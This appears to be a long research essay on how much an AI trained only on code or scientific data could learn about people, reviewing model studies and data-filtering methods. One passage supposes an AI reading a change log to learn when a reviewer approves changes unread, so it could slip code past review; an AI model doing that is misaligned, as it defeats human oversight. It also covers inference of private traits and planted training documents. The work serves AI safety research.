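General knowledge of people can also make a password easier to guess. A random six-digit code takes about 20 bits of information to identify, and a single guess has a one in a million chance of being right. If one user in a hundred chose 123456, an intruder who knew that people like easy sequences could try that code first and open one account in a hundred.

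### Deriving psychology from evolution and game theory

A strong reasoner might not need human data to guess that people like easy sequences, because any creature with limited memory would benefit from them. It could similarly infer that inspectors with limited time can't check everything and must let some things pass, and that creatures competing for food or mates can gain from misleading one another.

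Game theory also explains when selfish creatures should cooperate. Suppose two players each earn 3 points a round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperator earns 5. They play another round with probability w, and each stops cooperating for good if the other cheats. Cooperation then pays if

3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w)

which is true when w is at least one half. A reasoner could conclude that creatures who expect to meet again will often keep promises and punish those who don't.

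According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping relatives tends to spread when rb > c, where r is the relatedness, b the benefit to the relative and c the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene for helping siblings tends to spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses.

Some animal evidence supports convergence. Scrub jays that have stolen food from other birds will move their own stores if another jay watched them hide the food. The last common ancestor of jays and chimpanzees lived more than 300 million years ago, yet both take account of what a rival has seen. Deception and precautions against it may therefore be common among intelligent animals that compete.

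But the same theories often allow many outcomes. Game theory predicts that drivers in one country will keep to the same side of the road, but not which side. In repeated games with patient players, a huge range of customs can be stable, as long as everyone expects everyone else to follow them.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. A purely selfish player would accept any offer above zero, so the proposer should offer almost nothing. In experiments that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2001, the average offer ranged from 26% to 58% of the money across fifteen small societies. In two groups in New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, probably because large gifts there create obligations. A reasoner might guess that people care about fairness and reputation, but it couldn't calculate these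 figures from theory.

Evolution is just as unpredictable in detail. *The Power of Intelligence* argues that chaos limits prediction even for an arbitrarily high intelligence, because uncertainty about a chaotic system grows exponentially. For example, if a number x is repeatedly replaced by 4x(1 − x), uncertainty about it doubles at each step on average, so knowing x to 20 binary digits allows predictions for only about 20 steps. The rise of mammals depended partly on an asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which a reasoner could learn about from rocks but not from the theory of natural selection.

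A reasoner might not be able to derive what people value from reason alone. Chalmers contrasts Immanuel Kant, who thought that some values are more rational than others, with David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could value anything. Writing about the values of future AIs, Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. If Kant was right, a strong reasoner might work out what people ought to value, but it would still need evidence of what they do value. Evolution is also an unreliable guide to people's values. A reasoner might infer from it that people want as many surviving children as possible, but many people with plenty of food and money choose to have one or none.

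The case for convergence is strongest for strategy and weakest for customs and tastes. This is a problem for Kumar and Garrabrant's plan, because strategy includes most of what an AI would need to know to mislead people in general. Developers also couldn't keep it out by metering, because game theory is a branch of mathematics that a superhuman theorem prover could develop unaided, and the core of natural selection needs only copying, variation and unequal success.

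Such a reasoner would still have a theory of possible creatures instead of a theory of people. It would need data to tell which kind of creature had made its training corpus, but because the theory had already narrowed the options, the reasoner might learn a lot from a small amount.

### A ledger from three small data sets

Suppose a strong reasoner knows mathematics, physics, astronomy and the general theory of evolution, but no human language and nothing about life on Earth. It receives three data sets, along with an explanation of which numbers are times, wavelengths or amounts of gas:

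- A few hundred lines of code from an online shop, with a change log. The login page locks an account after five wrong guesses and offers a password reset. Another rule turns away customers whose recorded starting date is less than 18 × 31,557,600 seconds ago.
- The tables of the CIE's 1931 standard observer.
- Four years of daily nitrogen dioxide readings over one city, with the days numbered as in the code.

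| Level | Well supported | Plausible guess | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Makers exist | Something burns fuel on a seven-day schedule | The same kind of maker produced all three data sets | How many makers there are |
| 2. Bodies and senses | They tell lights apart in three independent ways | They live longer than 18 years and sleep once a day | Their size, shape and number of limbs |
| 3. Minds and societies | They coordinate their activity, and the shop expects failed logins | They forget, some impersonate others, and the young have fewer rights | What they find funny, sacred or shameful |
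| 4. Particular facts | The day with the least pollution is called "Sunday" | One contributor, "mk", approves most of the changes | Which city it is, why that day is special and who "mk" is |

The reasoner can identify Sunday only by combining the code with the pollution readings, because the readings contain no names and the code doesn't show that one day is different. A function in the code adds 4 to the day number, divides by 7 and uses the remainder to pick a name from a list, where remainder 0 gives "Sunday". Pollution is lowest on days 20,002, 20,009 and 20,016. Adding 4 to any of these gives a multiple of 7, so the function returns "Sunday" for all three. Even with both data sets, the reasoner would not know that the name refers to the sun or that some people go to church.

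The age rule suggests, but does not prove, that the shop's customers are living things. A reasoner that knows astronomy would recognise 31,557,600 seconds as a year, and could guess that the shop treats customers differently once they mature. But the customers might also be companies, whose ages can be counted from their founding dates. The login page's provision for forgotten passwords is some evidence that the customers are living things, since animals with limited memory often forget, but a company's employees could forget a password too.

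Readers cannot infer body size from the colour tables, because the experiment measured the patch of light as an angle. A large animal and a small one with the same receptors would produce the same numbers.

### Thirty-three bits for one person

Roughly 33 bits of information are enough to single out one of the world's 8 billion people, since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If one person in 200 writes programs, knowing that "mk" does so gives 7.6 bits. Knowing that "mk" is in a time zone that contains a sixteenth of humanity gives another 4. If the two clues are independent, they leave 2.5 million candidates.

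The calculation is useful only to someone who has a list of people to compare with the clues. An investigator with a staff directory could find "mk" at once, and would need only 8 bits to single out one of 250 employees. A domain-restricted AI without such a list could collect hundreds of bits about this contributor's hours, coding style and habits, but could not connect them to a name, a face or an address.

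For some purposes, an AI would need only the change log, which lists contributors. From it, the AI could learn that late on the sixth day of the week, "mk" approves almost anything within a minute. If the AI's own code went through the same review, it would know when to submit a change that it didn't want anyone to read closely.

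## What models trained on code and science know about people

Several existing models were trained mostly on code or scientific papers, so researchers can look for knowledge of people in them. But nearly all of these models were also trained on a great deal of ordinary prose. A code model that can report that people forget passwords might have learned this from login pages, or just as easily from an advice column.

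OpenAI's Codex, which powered the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, is a typical case. According to the blog post *GPT Lineage*, OpenAI made it by further training a GPT-3 model on code from GitHub. GPT-3 had already learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia, so nobody can tell which parts of Codex's knowledge of people came from code.

### Common sense and social bias in code models

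*Language Models of Code are Few-Shot Commonsense Learners* (Madaan, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex on everyday plans, such as how to serve pot pies on a plate. One task was to work out which steps must come before others. The researchers wrote each plan either as plain text or as a short Python program in which every step was an object, and gave the model a few examples to imitate. They ran the same test on text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model meant for text.

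| Model | Plan written as text | Plan written as a program |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 43 | 49 |
| Codex | 44 | 57 |

This doesn't show that code teaches common sense. The two models did about equally well with plain text, so Codex's advantage came mostly from its skill with programs. OpenAI had also built text-davinci-002 on the same version of Codex that the researchers used, so neither model had learned from text alone. Madaan and colleagues acknowledge that they could only guess what the training data contained.

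OpenAI's report on its Codex model, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), found that the structure of the model's programs could reflect stereotypes about gender, race and class, as well as assumptions about the form of people's names. Later researchers made this bias measurable. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines a function as fair if it gives the same result for any two people who differ only in a protected attribute, such as gender. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) gives the example of a function that adds points to a candidate's score for gender.

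Functions that fail this test are common. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) reports that 39% of the functions GPT-4 wrote were biased by gender and 40% by age. For GPT-4-turbo, the figure for age was 52%, and 84% of the 334 prompts produced at least one function biased by age when the researchers ran each prompt five times. *Uncovering and Quantifying Social Biases in Code Generation* (2023) compared Codex with several sizes of two other code models, InCoder and CodeGen, and found that larger models tended to write better but more biased code. *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026) cites audits that found bias in comments, variable names, and the rules that determine who gets access to something.

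*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) notes that such biases also appear in models trained specifically for coding, but these models are rarely trained only on code. CodeGen's developers first trained it on the Pile, a large collection of mostly ordinary text. InCoder's training data included Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and GPT-4 is a general model. None of these results shows that program files alone would teach a model stereotypes.

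The tests don't measure knowledge very directly either. If a prompt asks for a function that rates loan applicants, and the prompt lists age as an input, a model may use age only because it was listed.

### StarCoder and its training data

StarCoder is better evidence because its developers documented its training data. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) describe training a model with 15.5 billion parameters from scratch. They trained the base version, StarCoderBase, on 86 programming languages, records of code changes, notebooks that mix code with explanation, and GitHub issues, where people discuss bugs and requests. StarCoder itself is the same model with extra training on Python.

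About 20% of StarCoder's training data was natural language. Markdown, a format used mainly for documentation, took up a larger share than any programming language except Java. When choosing which GitHub issues to include, the developers treated the participation of at least two people as a sign of quality. The data therefore included many real discussions in which people complain, apologise and disagree.

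The developers tested its general knowledge with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and psychology.

| Model | Main training data | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 25% |
| CodeGen-Multi | The Pile, then code | 27.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | The Pile | 32.9% |
| StarCoderBase | Code, with about 20% natural language | 34.2% |
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | General text with some code | 35.1% |
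| LLaMA, 13 billion parameters | General text with some code | 46.9% |

If a model can answer some of the questions and guesses the rest, a score of 34.2% means that it can answer about 12% of them. The larger LLaMA model could answer about 29%. Li and colleagues give only the average over all subjects, so StarCoderBase may have gained its points in computer science rather than psychology. On five-option questions from the American law school admission test, it scored 19%, no better than guessing. CodeGen-Multi was trained on plenty of ordinary text and still did little better than chance, so a low score doesn't prove that a model has never learned about people.

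StarCoderBase had also picked up some stereotypes. In StereoSet, a model fills the gap in a sentence such as "our housekeeper is ___" with a stereotypical word, one that goes against the stereotype, or an unrelated one. An unbiased model would prefer the stereotypical word to its opposite half the time. StarCoderBase preferred it 55.5% of the time, compared with 63.4% for the larger LLaMA model. It chose meaningful words over unrelated ones almost as often as LLaMA did, so poor English alone doesn't explain its lower score. However, the score measures preference, and a model could know a stereotype well without preferring it.

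Code models can also reproduce personal data. Li and colleagues had 1,399 people in 35 countries mark such data in 12,000 files, more than half of them chosen because they were likely to contain some. The annotators found 22,950 items, including thousands of names and email addresses and about 600 passwords. The developers then trained a program to remove such items from the corpus, but they warn that StarCoder may still produce personal data. When Liang Niu and colleagues tried to extract private information from Codex in 2023, about 8% of their prompts succeeded. Such leaks are shallow level 4 knowledge, because a model can complete a line with someone's real email address without representing that the address belongs to a person.

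StarCoder's results suggest that a corpus most developers would call "code" can teach a model a little general knowledge and some mild stereotypes. They don't show how much of this came from the program files and how much from the conversations and documentation. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) also documents the training data of StarCoder's successor, but that model is no better for telling these sources apart because its developers added others, including Wikipedia.

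### Changing the share of code

A more direct approach is to train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of data. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained six models with 470 million parameters from scratch, each on 200 billion tokens. The share of code was 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%, and the rest was text with GitHub and Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, removed. The model trained only on code did far worse on trivia and other factual questions than the model trained only on text.

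In a second experiment, they started models on different data and then continued training them on mostly text. A model that began with an even mixture of code and text scored 21% higher on the factual questions than one that began with code alone. Petty and colleagues also found, in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, that a larger share of code can harm performance on tasks that measure real-world knowledge.

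These experiments avoid the main problem with Codex, since the researchers controlled all of the models' training data. But factual questions mostly test names, dates and places, which are level 4 facts. A model could fail all of them and still have learned from login pages that users make mistakes. It might also have learned something about people that it couldn't express in English. The code in the second experiment also wasn't free of prose, since a fifth of it was in markup languages, a category that includes Markdown.

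### Galactica

Scientific papers contain far more prose than program files. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that Meta trained on 106 billion tokens of mostly scientific material. Papers and abstracts made up 83% of the tokens, code 7% and reference works 6.5%. The rest was mainly databases of molecules and proteins, selected web pages, and exercises.

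Galactica's training data included material about people, although the model looks at first like a trial run for a domain-restricted AI. Its developers left psychology, economics, history, political science, philosophy and sociology out of one of its largest sources of papers because they doubted the quality of the papers. But they included six million Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange discussions of cognitive science and economics, millions of medical papers, and more than 9,000 questions from a test of common sense.

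Taylor and colleagues report their largest model's MMLU scores by subject. The comparison here is Chinchilla, a general model from DeepMind. Guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | Galactica | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 74.3% | 86.6% |
| Sociology | 72.6% | 91.0% |
| Human sexuality | 58.8% | 86.3% |
| Moral disputes | 56.6% | 77.5% |
| Moral scenarios | 24.2% | 36.5% |
| College biology | 68.8% | 79.9% |
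| Electrical engineering | 62.8% | 62.1% |
| College chemistry | 46.0% | 51.0% |
| High-school physics | 33.8% | 36.4% |

A model built for science did much better in psychology than in physics. This is partly because physics questions often require calculation, while psychology questions more often ask about terms and findings. Memorised test questions don't seem to explain the gap, since the score hardly changed when the developers removed the one psychology question that overlapped with the training data.

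The selection of sources did have some effect. Galactica trailed Chinchilla by 12 to 28 points in the first five subjects and by at most 11 in the other four. But Chinchilla was also trained on far more text, so the missing psychology papers alone can't explain the gap. On the moral scenarios, two other large general models, OPT and BLOOM, also scored close to chance. Each question requires judging two situations at once, and this format may have been harder for the models than the moral content.

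A model can know the findings of psychology without understanding a conversation, so Galactica's results on BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks, are also useful. Galactica recognised what a speaker wanted 89.5% of the time, the same as BLOOM. It interpreted indirect replies correctly 70% of the time, compared with 54% for BLOOM. On a task about what people know and believe, it scored 53%, behind BLOOM's 61%. It was also worse than OPT and BLOOM at recommending films. These results don't suggest that Galactica lacks an idea of people, though its knowledge is uneven. Taylor and colleagues point out that they did not separate the effect of the exercises from that of the papers.

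Taylor and colleagues, who developed Galactica, also tested it for bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. A neutral model would favour the more stereotyped sentence half the time. Galactica favoured it in 60.5% of pairs and OPT in 69.5%. Galactica was almost neutral on gender (51.9%) but slightly more biased than OPT on age (69.0% against 67.8%). Taylor and colleagues suggest that scientific text contains fewer stereotypes than the social media text in OPT's training data. This is plausible, but a low score is a poor guide to what the model has learned about stereotypes, because a psychology paper that measures prejudice can describe a stereotype in detail without endorsing it.

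The last test, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception as the answer. Galactica chose the true answer 26% of the time, OPT 21% and BLOOM 19%. Random choice would give about 23%, so the two general models, OPT and BLOOM, may have tended to choose the misconceptions. Galactica did slightly better, perhaps because its training data contained fewer of them. But a model that had learned both the misconceptions and their corrections could also score higher, so this test can't show that a model has learned less about human error.

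Newer scientific models tend to be worse evidence than Galactica, because their developers often start from a general model. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory built Intern-S1, released in 2025, by training the general model Qwen3 on trillions more tokens, many of them scientific. Intern-S1's knowledge of people could have come from either round of training.

### Player skill in a chess model

Chess is a much cleaner case because a record of moves contains no prose. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. The data did not include the players' names or their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. The models started with random weights and no rules, and were trained only to predict the next character in strings such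 as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The larger model, with 50 million parameters, still learned to make legal moves 99.8% of the time.

Karvonen then tested whether it had also learned to estimate how good the players were, using a linear probe. At each step, the model's activity at a given layer is a list of 512 numbers, a₁ to a₅₁₂. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂ + b

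The probe labels a player strong if the score is positive and weak if it is negative. A researcher fits the weights on games where the players' ratings are known, without changing the model, then tests the probe on other games. The probe is too simple to compute much on its own, so if it succeeds, the model has probably already done most of the computation needed to tell strong players from weak ones.

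The probe distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy using the trained model, and with 69.3% accuracy using the same kind of model before any training. The untrained model is a needed baseline because even random weights preserve some of the information in the moves. If weak and strong players are equally common, the probe got at least 0.55 bits about the player from the trained model and at least 0.11 bits from the untrained one, out of a possible one bit.

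By the data processing inequality, neither model's activity can contain more information about a player than the moves in the game do. Training made some of that information recoverable with a simple sum. The probe was less impressive at estimating exact ratings, partly because most of the players had similar ratings. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for the untrained model.

A probe can find information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the model's activity directly. He calculated the difference between its average activity in strong players' games and in weak players' games, then added that difference to the model's activity or subtracted it. The table shows how often the larger model then beat the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish.

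| Start of the game | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Board after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

According to Karvonen, the second row occurs because random moves look like the work of poor players, so the model predicts more poor moves. Adding skill partly corrects this. The model evidently uses something like an estimate of skill when it chooses a move.

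This result avoids the obstacle better than any other from trained models, because nobody gave the model information about players and it had no other source for it. It learned to estimate a trait of the players because doing so improved its predictions. By contrast, the classifiers that identify programmers by their style needed the programmers' names during training.

The result is also narrow, because the model needs only to estimate how good the moves in a game usually are, without representing that a person is making them. Chess records are also unusually direct, since every move is one player's decision, whereas several people and an automatic formatter may have changed a line of code. Still, a model that predicts code would benefit in the same way from estimating whether the programmer is careful, and a larger model could track more such traits.

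### Inferring an author's traits from short texts

General language models can infer many personal traits from a person's online comments. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits, including age, sex, income, occupation and where the person lived. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time. The answers counted as correct came from human annotators who had studied the same profiles, so the figure partly measures agreement with people's guesses.

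"Beyond Memorization: Violating Privacy via Inference with Large Language Models" gives the example of a comment about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. A hook turn is a right turn from the left-hand lane. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where the hook turn is a well-known local rule. That fact about Melbourne came from GPT-4's training data rather than from the comment, much as the decipherers of Linear B relied on place names they already knew from Homer.

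Newer systems can infer people's identities as well as their traits. In 2026, Simon Lermen and colleagues used language models to match pseudonymous accounts to the same people's other profiles, for example linking accounts on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, to LinkedIn profiles. At best, the models found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches they proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none.

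Such results roughly indicate the most that a domain-restricted AI might infer. A general model has been trained on text about cities, jobs and how people of different ages talk, so it needs only a few clues to connect a new text to a place, job or age group. A domain-restricted AI of similar ability could detect that certain programmers write alike, but it would have no list of jobs or cities to match them to. This estimate holds only at today's level of ability, since a model that reasons much better might find clues that GPT-4 missed.

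### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a capable model on a documented corpus without human prose and then tested what it knew about people. The closest attempts meet only some of these conditions. Karvonen's models were trained without prose but could only play chess. Aryabumi and colleagues trained models with a controlled share of code, but the models were very small by current standards and were tested mostly on questions of fact. PolyCoder, a 2022 model with 2.7 billion parameters, learned only from program files, but these still included programmers' comments.

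A better experiment would train two large models from scratch, one on program files and formal proofs without comments, documentation or discussions, and the other on the same files with the prose left in. Both would have to be good enough at programming for the result to be relevant to building a useful domain-restricted AI.

The first model would be awkward to test because it couldn't read a question in English. Researchers could instead use probes, as Karvonen did, to check whether the model's activity reveals how experienced a programmer is, or whether it differs between a form that a person will fill in and one that another program will. The same model with random weights would serve as a baseline.

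The researchers could also teach both models a small amount of English afterwards and compare how quickly each learned to answer questions about people. A third model that had never seen any code would show how much a model learns from the English alone. If the first model learned faster than the third, it might have picked up something about people from code, or it might just have become better at learning. To tell which, the researchers would need to include questions unrelated to people, such as questions about rocks or weather, and see whether the first model's advantage was smaller on those.

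## Removing human traces from technical training data

Anyone running this experiment, or building a domain-restricted AI for real use, would first have to remove human traces from the training data. This would probably take six steps: choose the sources, drop documents with a classifier, strip comments and metadata, rename identifiers, convert units, and remove known rhythms from measurements.

### Choosing sources and dropping documents

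Choosing sources takes the least work of any step, because text that was never collected doesn't need cleaning. Leaving out documentation and GitHub discussions would have removed much of the English from StarCoder's training data. But excluding a subject from one source doesn't remove what people wrote about it elsewhere. Galactica, for example, did well on psychology questions although its developers had left psychology out of one of their largest sources. Narrow sources also limit what a system can do, so one trained only on formal proofs couldn't write a payroll program.

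The next step is to drop unwanted documents from the sources that remain. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They listed suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", and dropped every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of the main training text. In the final phase of training, a less strict version of the filter first passed the flagged documents to a small classifier and dropped about 5%.

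O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but scored at chance on questions about dangerous biology when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, while earlier safeguards usually fail within a few hundred.

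However, the filtered models answered well when the researchers showed them a passage containing the answer. A domain-restricted AI would have the same weakness, because a user who pasted in a customer's complaint would give it evidence about people.

The filter also removed a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, but 56% of what it flags is harmless. Dropping whole documents wastes useful text, such as an article on hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* only once.

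Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. They wanted models to learn biology but not medicine, and in one version they replaced every medical token with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent unfiltered model used about one thirtieth of the computing power. The models trained without medical tokens scored near chance on two medical exams and did slightly worse at biology. But even a small increase in labelling errors made the method much less effective.

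Filtering can also leave its own trace. Models trained on the filtered data could still tell medical tokens from others almost as well as an unfiltered model, apparently because the medical tokens were unfamiliar. A strong reasoner that found a biology corpus with no mention of medicine might conclude that somebody had removed the medical content on purpose.

### Comments, metadata and names

Deleting the comments and change logs from a code repository would remove most of its prose, email addresses and time stamps. It would leave in the messages a program displays, such as "Your password is too short", and data such as the letters that stand for war and peace in the time zone database. It would also remove a useful record of how programmers find and fix bugs.

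Comments help with some tasks much more than others. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (2026) reports that models trained on commented code did two to three times better at fixing bugs when the test code also had comments. When it had none, training with comments made little difference. *Unsupervised Translation of Programming Languages* (2020) describes a model that learned to translate between programming languages without translated examples. Keeping comments in its training data raised its Java-to-C++ accuracy from 76.8% to 80.9%, perhaps because English comments look the same in both languages. Comments had no significant effect in three of the six translation directions.

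The next step is to replace names such as `send_invoice` with meaningless ones. *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) measured how often models completed a program correctly after such changes.

| Model | Original names | Anonymous names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9% | 65.4% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 62.2% | 58.3% | 40.9% |
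| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2% | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2% | 83.9% | 73.2% |

Anonymous names did little harm here, and one model improved. Misleading names did much more harm, which shows that the models rely on names when names are available.

Results on other tasks are mixed. *When Names Disappear* (2025) tested whether models could predict a program's output, which doesn't depend on the names in its code. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell from 76.6% to 70.2% under one renaming scheme, and DeepSeek V3's fell from 90.0% to 69.3% under another. This may be because the original names had helped the models recall programs they had memorised. In *Combining Static Code Analysis and Large Language Models Improves Correctness and Performance* (2026), the share of algorithms that models failed to recognise rose by 4–5 percentage points after renaming, but the models made fewer false identifications.

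All the models in these renaming tests were trained on code with ordinary names, so the results show only the effect of removing meaningful names from the test. A model trained without meaningful names might do better or worse.

If renaming changes `password` to `v81` in every file, the system can learn how the parts of a large project fit together, but it can also learn how people use `v81`, including that they often enter it incorrectly. Using a different replacement in each file obscures this pattern, but it also breaks the links between a program and the libraries it calls.

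Some names can be recovered from the code around them. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) tested three language models on 175,864 pieces of renamed code and found that they chose suitable names best when they could see the surrounding code and the functions it called. A domain-restricted AI wouldn't have the English words to choose from unless some files had escaped renaming.

### Units and rhythms

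Converting units removes little besides their names. A chair seat 45 cm high is 22.5% of the height of a 2 m doorway in any unit, so the proportions that fit a human body remain. Some conversions also require more data, such as lumens to watts, for which a developer would need the lamp's full spectrum.

Converting measurements to metric units can even add traces. The keys on a standard keyboard are three quarters of an inch apart, which converts to 19.05 mm. If enough measurements in a corpus are simple fractions of 25.4 mm (one inch), a reasoner can work out that the makers had a second unit. A developer could hide this pattern by adding random errors of several millimetres, but the dimensions would then be too inaccurate for uses such as matching bolts to holes.

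A simple correction may not remove a weekly rhythm from measurements. Suppose a city's pollution is 40 units on summer weekdays and 80 on winter ones, and is always 30% lower on Sundays. The average Sunday shortfall over the year is 18 units. A developer who adds 18 to every Sunday reading gets 46 in summer and 74 in winter, so Sundays still stand out, too high in summer and too low in winter. Dividing each Sunday reading by 0.7 would work in this example, but not where the size of the dip changes over the years, as it did in American cities.

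The correction also damages the science. Nitrogen dioxide affects how much ozone forms, so if a developer removed the weekly cycle from only one of them, ozone would seem to change every weekend for no reason. A developer can also remove only the rhythms and events that somebody has noticed. Researchers still don't know which features of an X-ray allow networks to predict a patient's race, so nobody can remove them selectively.

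### What a nearly perfect filter leaves behind

If a filter misses a share ε of N traces, about εN remain. For example, a script that deletes 99.9% of the timestamps from a million code changes leaves a thousand. In the day-of-rest example, twenty changes were strong evidence. To leave only twenty timestamps, the script would have to delete 99.998% of them.

Whether a thousand leftover traces are worth more than one depends on how they are related. If they are independent once the day of rest is fixed, the evidence from each one adds to the rest. If they are a thousand copies of the same entry, they contain no more evidence than one copy. Most real cases are in between, since one programmer's changes share that programmer's habits. For averages of n measurements that all have the same correlation ρ with one another, statisticians use

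effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 10.

Copies still matter because language models are more likely to memorise text that they see many times, even though the repetition adds no evidence. Repetition also makes a fact more likely to survive filtering, so common knowledge about people is the hardest to remove. If k documents state a fact in different words and the filter misses each one independently with probability ε, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. For ε = 0.1%, a fact has a 0.1% chance of surviving if it appears in one document, 63% if it appears in a thousand, and 99% if it appears in five thousand.

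A model can learn a lot from the little data that a filter misses. OpenAI removed non-English pages from the training text of GPT-2, its 2019 language model, but about 10 megabytes of French remained in the 40 gigabytes of text. Rathi and Radford recall that the model still picked up basic French from short phrases in English documents. They also warn that larger models might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples left after filtering. Shilov and colleagues cite research which found that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models and their training data grow. If the same is true of leftover traces, a developer who doubles the size of a corpus would have to halve the filter's error rate to get the same protection.

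### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the unwanted subject but try to keep what it learns in a small, reserved part of the network. Text labelled as belonging to the subject changes only that part, while unlabelled text can change any part of the network. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

One test of this method used children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing the model's Spanish. One run left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the part of the model reserved for Spanish was deleted, the model knew roughly as much Spanish as a normal model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Once the labelled stories have taught the reserved part some Spanish, unlabelled Spanish mostly changes that part too. With ordinary filtering, a model learns in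 full from any text the filter misses.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When they labelled only half of the training data, the model without the relevant modules did as well on the removed subjects as a normal model would after 60% of its training. With ordinary filtering, the figure was 85%. Knowing English accounts for some of the 60%, because it helps any model predict a virology paper.

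With complete labels, Roland and colleagues' method performed about as well as filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They acknowledge that perhaps no method can separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one if the two overlap heavily.

### Why viruses are easier to remove than people

This overlap is the main reason to doubt that these successes would carry over to knowledge of people. Dangerous virology comes from a small share of documents that contain distinctive words, but no list of words would catch every sign that people get tired, take turns or forget. Developers also need some of the evidence, such as login pages, to teach an AI to write secure software.

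O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering seems to work for precise knowledge, such as scientific facts, which a model can learn only from a few documents, but less well for general tendencies, such as writing toxic text. In other researchers' experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it.

If this is right, a developer could probably remove much of level 4, such as the names of people and institutions. The level that worries Kumar and Garrabrant is level 3, how minds and societies work in general. It would be harder to remove because a model can learn it without relying on any particular document.

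### Facts that no document states

A model may still infer a fact after every statement of it has been removed from the training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 to predict distances between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added small errors to the distances. No document stated which city each name stood for, but when asked, the trained model gave the right city, such as Paris, 56% of the time on average. It could also pick out a typical local food.

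The distances were enough to locate the city geometrically. One distance puts it somewhere on a circle, a second usually leaves two points, and a third determines which is correct. Surprisingly, the model combined thousands of separate examples without writing out any reasoning. When the researchers instead included up to 200 of the examples in the prompt and didn't let the model reason step by step, it essentially failed.

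In other tests, models worked out the rule behind a series of inputs and outputs, or how biased a coin was. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can also describe behaviour they were trained to show, even if the training data never describe it. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the ability grows with scale. But Treutlein and colleagues used specially built training data and found the ability unreliable in complicated cases. They thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to do this with dangerous knowledge, but that judgment may not hold for current models.

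The models also needed geography they had learned earlier. A domain-restricted AI with the same distances could place City 50337 on a globe, but it could call it Paris only if some other document had used that name for the same place. Facts about behaviour can be inferred with less outside knowledge. For example, a password reset function still implies that users forget their passwords, even if a developer deletes every sentence that says so.

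### Erasing a concept inside a model

Another approach leaves the data unchanged and removes a concept from the model's internal activity. LEACE, which Nora Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does this so that linear classifiers can't detect the concept. These classifiers add up weighted numbers, as Karvonen's chess probe did. Belrose and colleagues proved that such a classifier can learn nothing useful about a concept if and only if the average activity is the same for every value of the concept.

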